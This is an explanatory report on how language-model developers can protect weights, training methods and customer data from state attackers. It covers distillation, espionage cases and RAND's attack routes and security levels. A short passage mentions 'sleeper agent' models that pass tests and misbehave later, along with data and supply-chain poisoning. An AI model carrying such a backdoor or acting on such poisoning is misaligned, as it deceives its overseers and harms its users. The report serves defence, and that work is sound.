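# Securing large language models against nation-state attackers: attack routes, model protection and government guidance to developers

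## What a language model developer has to protect, and what a state attacker wants

A large language model is a computer program that continues text, one fragment at a time. Chatbots, coding assistants and software agents that carry out office work run on such models. A few large laboratories, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States and DeepSeek and Alibaba in China, build the most capable ones, known as frontier models. Many smaller firms train their own models or adapt someone else's. Governments now treat the technology as a strategic asset, which makes its developers a target for foreign intelligence services. *Trump Admin, US Businesses ‘Need To Be Wary’ Of AI Espionage* (Frudd, 2026) reports that Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, called state-sponsored espionage a reality when an interviewer asked him about AI companies in October 2026.

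### From training data to a running service

A language model cuts text into tokens, fragments that average about three-quarters of an English word. It turns each token into a list of numbers and puts these through a long series of multiplications and additions to calculate a probability for every token that might come next. The numbers it multiplies by are called weights, and what the model can do depends on their values.

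Training sets those values. The developer starts with random weights and has the program guess the next token in a stretch of text. A training algorithm compares the guess with the real token and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the guess. Pretraining repeats this step over an enormous body of text, on thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, which is usually much cheaper, the developer adjusts the same weights with sample answers, human ratings and tasks that a computer can mark, until the text predictor behaves like an assistant. The developer then saves the weights as files.

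Running the finished model is called inference. The provider loads a copy of the weights into the memory of chips in a data centre, which use them to compute an answer to each customer's question. Business customers usually connect through an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send queries to the provider's servers and get answers back without receiving a copy of the weights.

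Each of these stages involves something of value, starting with the training data. RAND (2024), a US research organisation, pointed out in its study of weight theft that developers often scrape this data from public sources or buy it from commercial suppliers, so a rival can often get similar material elsewhere. A developer's methods for cleaning, selecting and mixing the data are harder to obtain.

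That know-how is part of a developer's algorithmic insights, the techniques and design knowledge behind a model. These insights arise before and during pretraining (the model's architecture, the training algorithm), in post-training, and in inference, where engineers learn to serve the same model faster and on fewer chips. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that between 2012 and 2023 better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. The insights are spread across code on laptops, design documents, chat messages and researchers' memories, and an attacker could learn some of the most important ones by overhearing a phone call.

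The weights usually exist in more than one place. RAND identified five settings where a developer may have to protect them: the training cluster, the research environment where staff experiment on finished models, the company's internal use, the servers behind the public API, and the premises of any other organisation that runs its own copy.

Developers deliberately open their APIs to outsiders, and the customer traffic that passes through them can include source code, contracts and internal memos. An intelligence service may want this traffic for ordinary spying, and a rival developer may want it as training material. Anthropic has accused the Chinese companies Moonshot and DeepSeek of routing their own users' live conversations, some with sensitive content, through its Claude models and training on the replies, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns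 targeting its Claude models* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) describes foreign buyers of chat logs that other people produced with legitimate accounts.

### Taking, copying and corrupting

A state can have three aims against a developer. It can take the model, by stealing the weights or the knowledge of how to build them. It can copy the model's abilities by querying it and learning from the answers. Or it can corrupt the model, so that it fails or misbehaves when other people use it. NSA's *Super Intelligence Security Center*, the web page of the US National Security Agency's AI security unit, defines its subject as protecting systems "from learning, doing, and revealing the wrong thing". (US agencies have had to write "super intelligence" instead of "AI" since an executive order of 29 September 2026, as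 ExecutiveGov's *NSA Outlines Zero Trust Model for Operational Technology* explains.) Theft comes under "revealing", while corruption comes under "learning" and "doing". Copying fits less neatly, because the model reveals its abilities whenever it answers queries as intended.

A state that steals the weights immediately has a working model without having to train one. This is very valuable to a country that lacks enough advanced chips for training. Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls* reported in July 2026 on leaked remarks in which Liang Wenfeng, the head of DeepSeek, told investors that he needed 200,000 of Huawei's newest chips to train a frontier model and that Huawei could give him 16,000. A state with stolen weights would still need chips for inference. It would need many to serve a whole population, but far fewer if a military unit used the model to search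 for flaws in foreign software.

Stolen insights give a thief no immediate capability, but the thief can apply a better training method to one generation of models after another. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore consider some insights more valuable than any single model. They add that a training recipe is useful only to someone with the chips, data and engineers to carry it out. China has all three to some degree. A state without them could still sell or trade the recipe.

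The Cipher Brief's opinion piece *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* argues that state attackers most want the models developers have not yet released, because these are more advanced than anything on sale and some are built to speed up AI research. A state that stole one could put it to military and cyber use, have it help develop the next model, or train smaller and cheaper models on its output. The piece gives no evidence that such a theft has happened, but a later disclosure makes the motive more plausible. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* reports that Anthropic has disclosed a method by which future quantum computers might attack even the newer encryption designed to resist them. The threat remains largely hypothetical, and US agencies saw no immediate and widespread danger in recent AI advances. But a code-breaking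 method is most useful to a spy before defenders learn of it, and until the developer announces it, the spy could find it on the developer's own systems.

An attacker can copy a model without breaking in by querying it and training another model on its outputs, a technique called distillation. The NSA, CISA and FBI accuse six Chinese firms of this in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), and say that it lets such firms develop frontier models considerably faster and more cheaply. The agencies judge that the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns, which is a weaker claim than saying that it ordered them. China rejects the accusations, according to Tom's Hardware.

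It is hard to tell how much copying saves. According to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026), the agencies dispute DeepSeek's reported cost of $5.6 million for training one of its models because it leaves out the true cost of data obtained by distillation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that DeepSeek had limited the figure to the final training run, so it was never a full account of the cost. Similarly, according to Transformer, nobody outside Moonshot knows how much of Kimi K3's ability came from American models and how much from the company's own engineers. Copying does seem to be limited to what the API serves, so a copyist cannot reach a model that the developer has kept in-house.

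Corrupting a model gives a state influence over systems its adversary relies on, though not a model of its own. Researchers have built "sleeper agent" models, which look harmless in tests and misbehave later, and The Cipher Brief's piece warns that China could use such methods against AI intended for American infrastructure or defence. The researchers controlled the training themselves, whereas an outsider would first need a way to interfere with it, such as poisoning the training data.

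### Why the weights are a special case

Model weights are attractive to steal because they cost far more to produce than to use. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and puts the computing cost of running such a model at under half a cent per thousand tokens. At that rate, GPT-4's training budget would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens of output, or over 11 trillion words. These figures date from 2024, and the models are several generations old.

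The result of all that spending is one set of files. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a drive the size of a matchbox. Someone with physical access to the server could easily carry that away, but a remote attacker has to transfer terabytes over the internet, which is much easier to notice than the theft of a password. RAND concentrated on weights partly because their size makes them easier to defend than the architecture, which an engineer can memorize and many more employees need to know. Most staff who use a model also don't need to read its weights, so a developer can put a narrow interface between the staff and the weights.

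A developer cannot recall a stolen model, and changing passwords, closing accounts and fixing the vulnerability will not stop the copy from working. To run it, the thief needs only chips and the architecture, which the structure of the weights may reveal. The developer cannot enforce its usage rules, monitor use or ban accounts on the thief's servers. RAND counted one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing press reports about Meta in 2023 and the French company Mistral in 2024. A stolen model loses value as newer ones overtake it, but one that can already help with something dangerous remains a threat.

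### Closed and open weights

The discussion so far has assumed closed weights, which stay on machines that the developer controls or has approved, but some developers publish their weights. CSIS's *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate* defines open models as those with widely available weights. Anyone with suitable hardware can download such a model, run it and alter it. Theft is then no longer an issue, and RAND sees no value in securing particular copies of a model that is already public. Some analysts cited by CSIS argue that publication itself helps adversaries. Developers have to settle that question before release, because publication can't be reversed.

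Attackers can still tamper with open models, either by offering an altered copy under a familiar name or by slipping malicious code into a shared software component. People who download a model trust that its files are the ones the developer made and that the software around them is clean. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted rated the poisoning of open-source machine-learning components as highly feasible for every class of attacker, including amateurs. A developer of open models should therefore care more about whether users can check the weights than about who holds them.

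A developer that publishes its model's weights can still keep its training data, the methods for its next model and its customers' conversations private. If a firm adapts an open model, the original weights are public, but the adapted weights may be a trade secret.

### How states differ from other attackers

State attackers differ from other attackers most plainly in scale. RAND sorts attackers into five classes. A criminal syndicate in the third class might put ten professionals and $1 million into an operation, while a leading state might put a thousand specialists and $1 billion into its top priority. RAND examined 38 routes to the model weights, and its experts thought that probably only state-level attackers could use eight of them.

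States can also wait. According to RAND, most of the advanced intrusions that investigators eventually find have lasted for years. The NSA warns that adversaries already collect encrypted data in the hope of decrypting it later, CBS News reported. This threatens customers' secrets more than model weights, because a model will probably be obsolete by then, while a diplomatic cable or medical record may still be sensitive.

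Intelligence services have long recruited insiders by bribing or blackmailing employees, or by getting their own candidates hired. Companies and criminals bribe people too, but a state can offer more and make stronger threats, especially when an employee has family within its borders. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that experts consistently ranked human sources as the top threat to insights.

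A state also makes the law on its own territory. RAND lists legal cover and the interception of communications networks among a state attacker's resources. A supplier with a factory in the country, or a telecoms company that carries the developer's traffic, may be unable to refuse the state's request. RAND mostly assumes a foreign thief who must work in secret, and warns that developers have a much harder task if their own country's intelligence service is willing to use state power against them.

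Almost anyone can try to attack a software supply chain by planting bad code in a public software library. Tampering with the hardware supply chain is harder because it takes physical access, relationships with manufacturers or a long-running presence. Most amateurs and lone professionals can't get these, but a state can easily get them.

Attackers can also use unpublished software flaws, known as zero-days because the maker has had no days to fix them. A capable criminal may find or buy one, but the best-equipped states keep a stock. RAND argues that a state has already paid for its tools and can use them many times, so one more victim costs it far less than the full price of an attack. This undermines the common assumption that a target is safe if a break-in through a web browser would cost $500,000 and the target is not worth that much.

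These judgements about states are less certain than those about criminals, because RAND's experts agreed well on what weaker attackers can do but much less on what states can do. Many of RAND's national security interviewees said that the great majority of top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public, so the public record probably understates the danger. But even the most capable states rarely mount their largest operations, and they have to choose their targets.

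A small developer faces the same attackers with far fewer resources. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) warn in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* that strict security standards could favour large laboratories, which have money and technical expertise, and keep smaller firms out of the market. A company of thirty people may have one employee for security and no contact in any intelligence service. However, it has fewer copies of its weights to track and fewer people who know its methods. It can also rent a good deal of protection, since RAND notes that modern cloud platforms include many safeguards and advises organisations at the basic level to use existing products instead of building their own. A state is also unlikely to mount a billion-dollar operation against a model well behind the frontier. But RAND estimates that the leading cyber powers can each run more than a hundred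 lesser operations a year, and they may be interested in what a small firm holds for others, such as a government customer's documents or a larger laboratory's code.

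## Publicly known cases of state targeting, and how strong the evidence is

Only a few thefts of secrets from developers of large AI systems are publicly documented, and the trial judge set aside the only jury verdict that tied such a theft to a foreign government. Government agencies and security companies accuse Chinese hackers of targeting AI research, but they publish little of their evidence.

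The claims in these cases come from courts, government agencies, companies and the press. Court findings are the most thoroughly tested, because in an American criminal trial the defence can challenge every piece of evidence and the jury has to be sure beyond reasonable doubt. A government agency that blames a foreign state may have evidence from seized servers or intercepted messages, but it usually keeps some of that evidence secret, and the accused cannot challenge it. A company knows its own systems but has a reputation to protect. The reliability of a press report depends on its sources, who are often anonymous.

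Each claim in a case needs its own grade for strength of evidence. A court may have established that an employee took files, while the evidence that a foreign government was behind it is much weaker.

| Case | What the person or group got | Best evidence | Link to a state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linwei Ding at Google, 2022–23 | Over 2,000 pages on AI supercomputers | Court finding of theft | Jury found one; judge overturned it; appeal pending |
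| OpenAI's internal forum, 2023 | Staff discussions of the company's technology | Press report | None; executives believed the hacker was a private individual |
| Mercor, a supplier of AI training work | Information about Anthropic's practices | Press report | None alleged |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Use of a restricted model | Press report; Anthropic confirmed an investigation | None alleged |
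| Phishing and hacking aimed at AI research, 2025–26 | Unclear | Statements by security companies | Chinese groups, according to those companies |
| Integrity Technology Group, since 2021 | Mailboxes, mostly outside the AI industry | Government attribution | Agencies allege links to the Chinese government |

### Linwei Ding and Google's supercomputers

Google hired Linwei Ding, a Chinese software engineer, in 2019, and his job gave him access to confidential material on the data centres where the company trains its models. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he uploaded more than two thousand pages of it from Google's network to his personal account on Google's cloud service between about May 2022 and April 2023. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded the files to his own computer.

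The files described how Google builds a supercomputer for AI, including its custom chips, its systems based on graphics processors, the network cards that connect them, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one machine. They could have helped a rival build the machines that train a model. The department's list of stolen secrets does not include model weights, so the files would not have given the rival a model to run.

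While Ding was copying the files, he was also discussing a job as chief technology officer at a young Chinese company, around June 2022, and by early 2023 he was setting up his own company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes a Zhisuan document from November 2023 on Google's computing platform: "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". Prosecutors also said that an intern used Ding's identification card at Google several times while Ding was in China, to make it look as if he was at work.

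The US Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft* announced four counts of theft of trade secrets in March 2024. In February 2025, its *Superseding Indictment Charges Chinese National* raised this to seven and added seven counts of economic espionage. Published figures for the amount taken vary. Mint gives more than 500 files, while NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* cites more than 1,000 from the 2025 indictment. The figure of two thousand pages comes from the evidence at trial, so it is the best one to use.

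Ding's lawyers argued that the documents were not trade secrets, and one told the jury, "He never used them, he never transferred them," according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026). The jury convicted him on all fourteen counts on 29 January 2026, and the FBI called it the first conviction for economic espionage involving AI.

On 20 August, less than seven months after the verdict, Judge Vince Chhabria overturned the economic espionage part of it, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). He ruled that there was insufficient evidence that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit a foreign government, which the theft counts did not require prosecutors to prove. His order, as Mint quotes it, concerned what Ding knew or intended between May 2022 and April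 2023, when he copied the files. The clearest sign of a link to the state came later, in late 2023, when Ding applied to a government talent programme in Shanghai and wrote that he wanted to help China reach the international level in computing infrastructure.

On 1 September, Judge Chhabria sentenced Ding for the thefts to one day less than twelve months in prison and two years of supervised release. Ding must also pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine, according to Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026). Chhabria thought the standard range of zero to six months was too low for what he called a systematic and brazen theft. The Justice Department is appealing the loss of the espionage counts, according to the Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026), and MLex's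 *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that Ding is appealing his conviction.

On 19 October the US State Department sanctioned Zhisuan, the start-up incubator MiraclePlus and three related companies. It stated that Zhisuan had knowingly taken part in or benefited from a significant theft of trade secrets, and that MiraclePlus had given Zhisuan seed money for a stake. MiraclePlus denies having invested, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*, and China's commerce ministry says that the country's AI achievements have nothing to do with stolen secrets. Sanctions don't require a trial, so the State Department's finding ranks as government attribution. It is about a company, which is a weaker claim than saying that Beijing ordered the theft.

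The Ding case is strong evidence that one employee with ordinary access could copy a frontier developer's secrets for about a year and offer them to investors abroad, but weak evidence of a state operation. Ding may have been an entrepreneur who hoped that the Chinese government would reward him. Such a person would be harder for counter-intelligence to spot than a recruited agent, because there would be no handler or secret communication to find.

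### Intrusions and leaks at OpenAI, Mercor and Anthropic

Early in 2023 a hacker got into an online forum where OpenAI's employees discussed the company's technology. The New York Times revealed the breach in 2024, and other outlets repeated its account. According to ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach* (2024), the hacker took details about the design of OpenAI's products, but apparently no training data, algorithms or customer data. Fox Business' *Hacker accessed OpenAI's internal AI details in 2023 breach* adds that the hacker did not reach the systems where the company builds and stores its models.

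Nobody has publicly attributed this breach to a state, although people sometimes cite it as foreign espionage. OpenAI's executives believed that the hacker was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government, so they did not inform federal law enforcement. They told staff and the board in April 2023 but did not disclose the breach publicly, on the grounds that the hacker had taken nothing belonging to customers or partners. The belief that the hacker acted alone may well be right, but it is the company's own reported judgement, which the FBI had no chance to test.

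Two linked leaks in 2026 involved Anthropic. In April the company announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities that it offered only to selected organisations. A small group in a private Discord channel was using it the same day, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that one member worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group guessed the model's web address using information about Anthropic's earlier practices, which other hackers had obtained from Mercor, a start-up that does AI training work. The group still had access when Bloomberg published its story.

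Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a supplier's systems, and said it had found no evidence of any effect on its core systems. Nobody has suggested that the group involved worked for a state, and it reportedly did not use the model for cyberattacks. The group could only send queries to the model, and the weights stayed on the servers, so the provider could still cut off the group's access.

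The case is most useful to defenders as an indication of how hard the restriction was to bypass. Amateurs got past it within a day by combining one contractor's access with details from a breach at another supplier. A state intelligence service could presumably do the same, and would be less likely to tell the press.

Some claims have weaker evidence behind them. Jacob Coxon, who worked at OpenAI and then at Anthropic until September 2026, said on a podcast that he was "90% sure" that Chinese spies were already inside both companies. NDTV's *China Already Has Spies At Anthropic And OpenAI* reports his argument that the laboratories hire quickly and vet little. Such practices would make it easier for a spy to get in, but Coxon identified no spy or incident, so his claim is an informed guess.

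### Hacking campaigns that agencies and security companies attribute to China

Security companies have reported that Chinese hackers go after AI research. Infosecurity Magazine's *How AI Is Transforming China's Nation-State Hacking Operations* summarises Google research from September 2026, which found Chinese groups targeting proprietary AI research and models, both at AI laboratories and at organisations that use AI in government, the military, healthcare and the media. The security company Proofpoint has followed a campaign since at least April 2025 in which a group it calls TA419 tried to trick AI policy specialists at American think tanks, universities and law firms into giving away their passwords.

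These reports are the most direct public evidence that state-aligned hackers want AI secrets. But they are company statements about targeting, which includes failed attempts, and they do not show that anyone took a model or a training method. TA419's targets suggest that a state may also want to know what American experts expect and recommend, and a lawyer's mailbox can be more useful for that than a laboratory's code.

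A broader warning followed on 8 October 2026, when the FBI, the NSA and agencies from six other countries published an advisory on Integrity Technology Group, a Chinese security company. The NSA (2026) lists information technology among the affected sectors, along with government services, manufacturing and healthcare, but its announcement names no AI developer. The advisory is therefore evidence of how such groups work and who might be exposed, but does not document an attack on an AI laboratory.

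The methods it describes are fairly ordinary. According to The Hacker News' *FBI Says China-Linked Hackers Ran Portal Giving Third Parties Access* (2026), the hackers use a tool with over 1,300 scripts to search websites for known flaws, guess passwords for Microsoft email accounts and copy whole mailboxes. They also run a web application that lets unnamed third parties read the stolen mail. Because the hackers use free, public tools, the agencies infer that they tend to look for more vulnerable targets. A small AI developer with weak passwords could therefore attract them even if its work doesn't interest Beijing, and its mailboxes would probably hold research plans and customers' documents.

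The agencies have better evidence than usual because the FBI recovered and observed some of it during several investigations of Integrity Technology Group. Christopher Wray, then the FBI's director, said in 2024 that the company's chairman had publicly admitted to gathering intelligence for Chinese security agencies. In January 2025, the company said American accusations had no factual basis. But the advisory uses one label, "the threat actors", for both the company and the hackers it equips, and does not specify who carried out which break-in. It also gives no date for any theft and no number of victims.

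The agencies' most specific accusation about AI developers, made in their distillation advisory, is against Chinese companies rather than state hackers, as Townsend (2026) reports in *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*.

### Using AI to attack is a different matter

Many reports about states and AI describe hackers who use a language model as a tool, for example to speed up their campaigns. Their targets are ministries, power companies or telecoms firms, and the model's developer loses no secrets. Yet people often cite these reports as evidence that states are attacking AI developers. The two subjects are easy to confuse, and Infosecurity Magazine covers both in the same article.

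State hackers can get a model's help without stealing one, either by opening an account with a commercial provider under a false name or by downloading an open model and running it on their own machines. The magazine cites an October 2026 report by TrendAI, which found that Chinese developers increasingly produce capable open models, which let users avoid foreign services and their restrictions.

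A developer can classify a new report by asking whose systems the attacker entered and what they took. If a spy used a chatbot to write a phishing email to a ministry, the ministry is the victim, and the chatbot's provider has to deal with a customer who broke its rules. If the email went to the provider's own engineers to get their passwords, the provider is the target, regardless of what software wrote it. States that use AI for hacking have a motive to steal better models, but that motive alone does not show that they have tried.

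### Has a state stolen a frontier model's weights?

As of December 2026, no state theft of a frontier model's weights has been publicly confirmed. Ding took documents about infrastructure, the OpenAI intruder took staff discussions, and the Mythos group got access to a running service. The weights in the Meta and Mistral leaks that RAND counted ended up in public circulation, which an intelligence service would have little reason to want. In early December, the fifteen newest documents on the NSA's public list dated from late July to late November. They included the advisories on copying and on Integrity Technology Group, but no title on the list referred to stolen weights. However, the agency keeps some of its guidance behind a login for Defense Department staff.

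This lack of public reports is weaker evidence than it seems, because someone who copies a model's weights leaves the originals in place and the service running. The developer may notice nothing wrong unless it logs and checks who reads the weights and how much data leaves its network. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Nation-State Threat Activity Falls Sharply in Q2 and Q3 2026* (2026) notes that Weaver Ant, a group linked to China, spent more than four years inside an Asian telecoms company before anyone noticed. The article also reports that the security company Trellix's detections of Chinese state activity fell by 41.4% between April and September 2026, but Trellix's researchers warned that the hackers may have changed targets or become harder to detect.

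A victim that notices a breach may keep quiet about it, as OpenAI did for more than a year. Governments may also stay silent, because an agency that learned of a theft by spying on the thief would expose its source by announcing it. A stolen model might also never appear in public, for example if a military unit ran it on a closed network. If a foreign company trained its own model on the stolen model's answers, outsiders would struggle to tell the result from ordinary distillation through the API.

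As a rough calculation, suppose someone starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that a state has stolen the weights of a frontier model. If half of all such thefts would have become public by now, the lack of a public case should lower that estimate to about 33%. If only one in ten would have become public, the estimate should fall only to about 47%. Nobody knows the real share, but what RAND's interviewees said about the secrecy of top-level state attacks points towards the smaller effect. The lack of a public case should never raise the estimate, though, so it is a mistake to treat it as a sign of the thieves' skill.

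For a small developer, having detected no theft is even weaker evidence that none occurred. Google could reconstruct what Ding had uploaded because the files passed through its network into its own cloud service. A firm that keeps access records for only a few weeks may be unable to find out whether anyone copied its model, even after a warning from the FBI.

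## Listing the attack routes and choosing a level of security

Too few cases are public to show how a state would steal a model, so developers have to plan from a list of possible routes. RAND's 2024 study, *Securing AI Model Weights*, provides such a list, estimates which attackers could use each route, and defines five levels of protection. The researchers interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior employees of frontier AI companies and six government specialists in information security.

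### Thirty-eight ways to reach the weights

RAND included a route in its list of attack vectors if it found a real attack of that kind on any digital system, not just on an AI developer. It also included some routes that most of the experts who commented thought were likely to appear soon, and a few that several experts vouched for without public evidence. The examples below mix real cases with simple illustrations.

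| Category | Attack vectors | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | Flaws with a patch that the victim has not installed; reported flaws without a full patch; individual zero-days; a ready stock of zero-days | The SamSam ransomware of 2015–18 used flaws known since 2010–12 |
| Compromising credentials | Tricking staff; guessing or cracking passwords; using exposed passwords or keys; expanding limited access | A fake login page collects an engineer's password |
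| Undermining access control | Weak encryption or authentication; deliberate backdoors; coding errors; secret material that defeats a protocol | A stolen signing key lets a thief issue valid login passes |
| Bypassing the security system | Wrong settings; extra, less secure copies; less secure ways to log in | Someone leaves a copy of the weights on an old research server |
| AI-specific attacks | Flaws in machine-learning software; sabotage of its supply chain; prompts that make a system run code; extraction (working out weights from a model's responses); distillation | A customer's prompt makes the provider's server run a hidden program |
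| Difficult access to data or networks | Reaching networks with no outside connection; side channels (physical traces of a computation); wiretaps | A receiver picks up radio signals from a working chip |
| Physical access | Direct access to sensitive machines; planted portable devices; access to devices elsewhere; evading entry controls; breaking hardware protections; armed break-in; military takeover | A $180 USB cable gives an attacker full remote control of a device |
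| Supply chain | Services and equipment; outside code and infrastructure; vendors who hold information | The Mercor leak exposed Anthropic's practices |
| Human intelligence | Bribes; extortion; placing a candidate; leverage over the organisation; access that the organisation approves | A spy applies for a research job |

The list leaves out poisoned training data and most prompt injection, because attackers are less likely to use these to steal weights. Investing in protection against one category of attack does not make up for a gap in another; for example, guards at the data centre can't protect a forgotten copy of the weights on a research server.

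### Five classes of attacker

RAND sorts attacks by operational capacity (OC), meaning the people, time, money and access behind a single operation. It then defines a security level (SL) for each class.

| Class | Size of operation | Matching level (RAND's wording in quotation marks) |
|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | SL1 "can likely thwart amateur attempts" |
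| OC2, opportunistic professionals | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | SL2 "can likely thwart most professional opportunistic efforts" |
| OC3, crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or one insider with far less money but real access | SL3 "can likely thwart cybercrime syndicates or insider threats" |
| OC4, standard state operations | A hundred specialists, a year, up to $10 million, with state resources | SL4 "can likely thwart most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions" |
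| OC5, top-priority state operations | A thousand specialists, years, up to $1 billion, with access built up over decades | SL5 "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most top-priority operations" by the states with the strongest hacking abilities |

The classes describe operations, so one group can appear in several. A skilled gang's operation counts as OC1 if it uses the same attack on thousands of companies, but as OC3 if it spends months on one target. Insiders are in the same class as crime syndicates because defending against either takes a similar investment, although the measures only partly overlap.

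### Which attackers can use which route

The experts scored each attack vector from 1 to 5 for each class. A score of 1 means up to a 20% chance of success, and each further point adds 20 percentage points, so 5 means more than 80%. The researchers showed the experts tentative scores, collected corrections and held workshops. The published scores roughly reflect the middle of the experts' opinions.

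The figures refer to one operation against an average technology company with SL1 security. An attack counts as a success if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even if other steps remain. If a vector involves defeating a particular defence, the experts assumed the company had that defence.

In RAND's table, attacks on software that the victim has not updated score 3, 4, 4, 5 and 5 from the weakest class of attacker to the strongest, so even an amateur has about a 50% chance of success. The breach of LastPass, a password manager, began this way, through a flaw in media software on an employee's personal computer that the maker had patched more than two years earlier. Tricking staff scores 3, 4, 5, 5 and 5, bribery scores 1, 1, 4, 4 and 5, and getting the attacker's own candidate hired scores 1, 1, 1, 3 and 5. Reaching a network with no outside connection scores 1, 1, 2, 2 and 4.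 Disconnecting a network would therefore defeat most standard state operations, but a top-priority one would still have a 60–80% chance of success.

Nine attack vectors score 1 for all three weaker classes of attacker and higher for at least one class of state operation, although the study's text gives the total as eight. They include side channels, armed break-ins and leverage over the organisation. A company that worries only about criminals can reasonably ignore them.

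The scores are easy to misread because each covers one attempt at one step. A theft that takes three steps, each with a 70% chance of success, succeeds about 34% of the time. But if ten groups each have a 10% chance (a score of 1), the chance that at least one succeeds is about 65%. Both calculations assume independent outcomes, but a single flaw may help every attacker at once.

Some of the scores now look too low. Distillation gets only 1, 1, 2, 2 and 3, yet American agencies accuse six Chinese companies of doing it on an industrial scale, though RAND marked it as an attack that could change very rapidly. AI has also become much better at hacking. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, reports that two models in April 2026 showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability since its tests began. An amateur with such a model may now find software flaws that only a professional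 could find in 2024, so a developer should treat the low scores for weak attackers on software routes as minimums.

### What the levels do not promise

RAND lists minimum measures for each level, in addition to those for the levels below. A measure generally belongs to the lowest level whose attackers score above 1 on the attack vector that the measure counters. Defences against bribery therefore start at SL3, and defences against planted candidates start at SL4. The researchers then adjusted the lists with the experts, who largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but increasingly disagreed at higher levels.

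SL1 is roughly what a company gets from modern cloud services and standard security products, and RAND considers it adequate only against the most trivial attackers. SL2 means good industry practice throughout the company, but it does not cover insiders, who are one of the biggest risks at that level. SL3 adds controls on staff who work with the weights, but does not guarantee protection against a state that targets the company.

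SL4 is meant to stop only "most" of such a state's standard operations. If a defence stops 90% of them and the developer faces five, the chance that at least one gets through is about 41%. The wording weakens from "can likely" for SL4 to "could plausibly be claimed to" for SL5. RAND wrote in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) are turning it into a detailed standard, but their *SL5 Standard for AI Security* also claims only that it "could plausibly thwart" such operations.

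None of the definitions gives a period of time. A system that will probably survive one year of attacks may not survive five.

### Four questions for choosing a level

In its 2026 study of algorithmic insights, RAND describes its framework as a way to determine what protection a developer would probably need to secure a given asset against a given class of attacker. To choose a security level, the developer first has to specify the asset and the attacker.

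The choice of security level can start with what the model could do in the wrong hands, compared with what a thief could download for free. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also starts from capability levels at which a model could pose severe risks. Developers can still disagree about the right protection for a given danger. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, who led the RAND study, criticised an earlier version of the framework for assigning only SL2 to models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. According to the commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the April 2026 version raised the standard for misuse risks to "Security Level 2+", which adds measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers.

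The developer then asks who would want the model, how long the protection must last, and how much research speed it is willing to give up. Numbers make the last two questions easier to answer.

Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, found in May 2026 that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January, and that the gap had widened slightly since October 2025 (*The Epoch Brief*, 2026). Stealing a closed model on its release day therefore gains an attacker about four months over waiting for an open equivalent, and stealing it three months before release gains about seven. A standard state operation can take a year, so one that began on release day could deliver the model eight months after the open equivalent appeared.

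Each model's lead may last only months, but an intruder who has spent a year inside the developer's network can steal the newest model instead of the one that first attracted the attack. The developer therefore has to protect the systems that hold its models for as long as it keeps training new ones.

The average also hides differences between abilities. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* found in October 2026 that the best open model was six to seven months behind the best closed models at hacking. AISI had put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten. CAISI, the US government's AI standards centre, since renamed CAISSI, judged the open model GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models. These figures can't show how soon open models will catch up in other dangerous fields, such as biology.

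A dangerous ability also stays dangerous after a newer model overtakes it. If a model can find flaws in hospital software, protecting it is valuable until the hospitals have fixed them. Suppose the fixes take twelve months and open models catch up in seven. Hospitals would then have at most seven months before others had the same ability, and if the model were stolen in the second month, they would lose five of those months. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports AISI's warning that the shrinking gap between open and frontier models leaves defenders less time to prepare.

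RAND expects SL4 to reduce productivity and convenience much more than the lower levels do. Its experts disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some thought the weights could not be secure unless the number fell to the low tens, while others considered such a cut unnecessary or unworkable.

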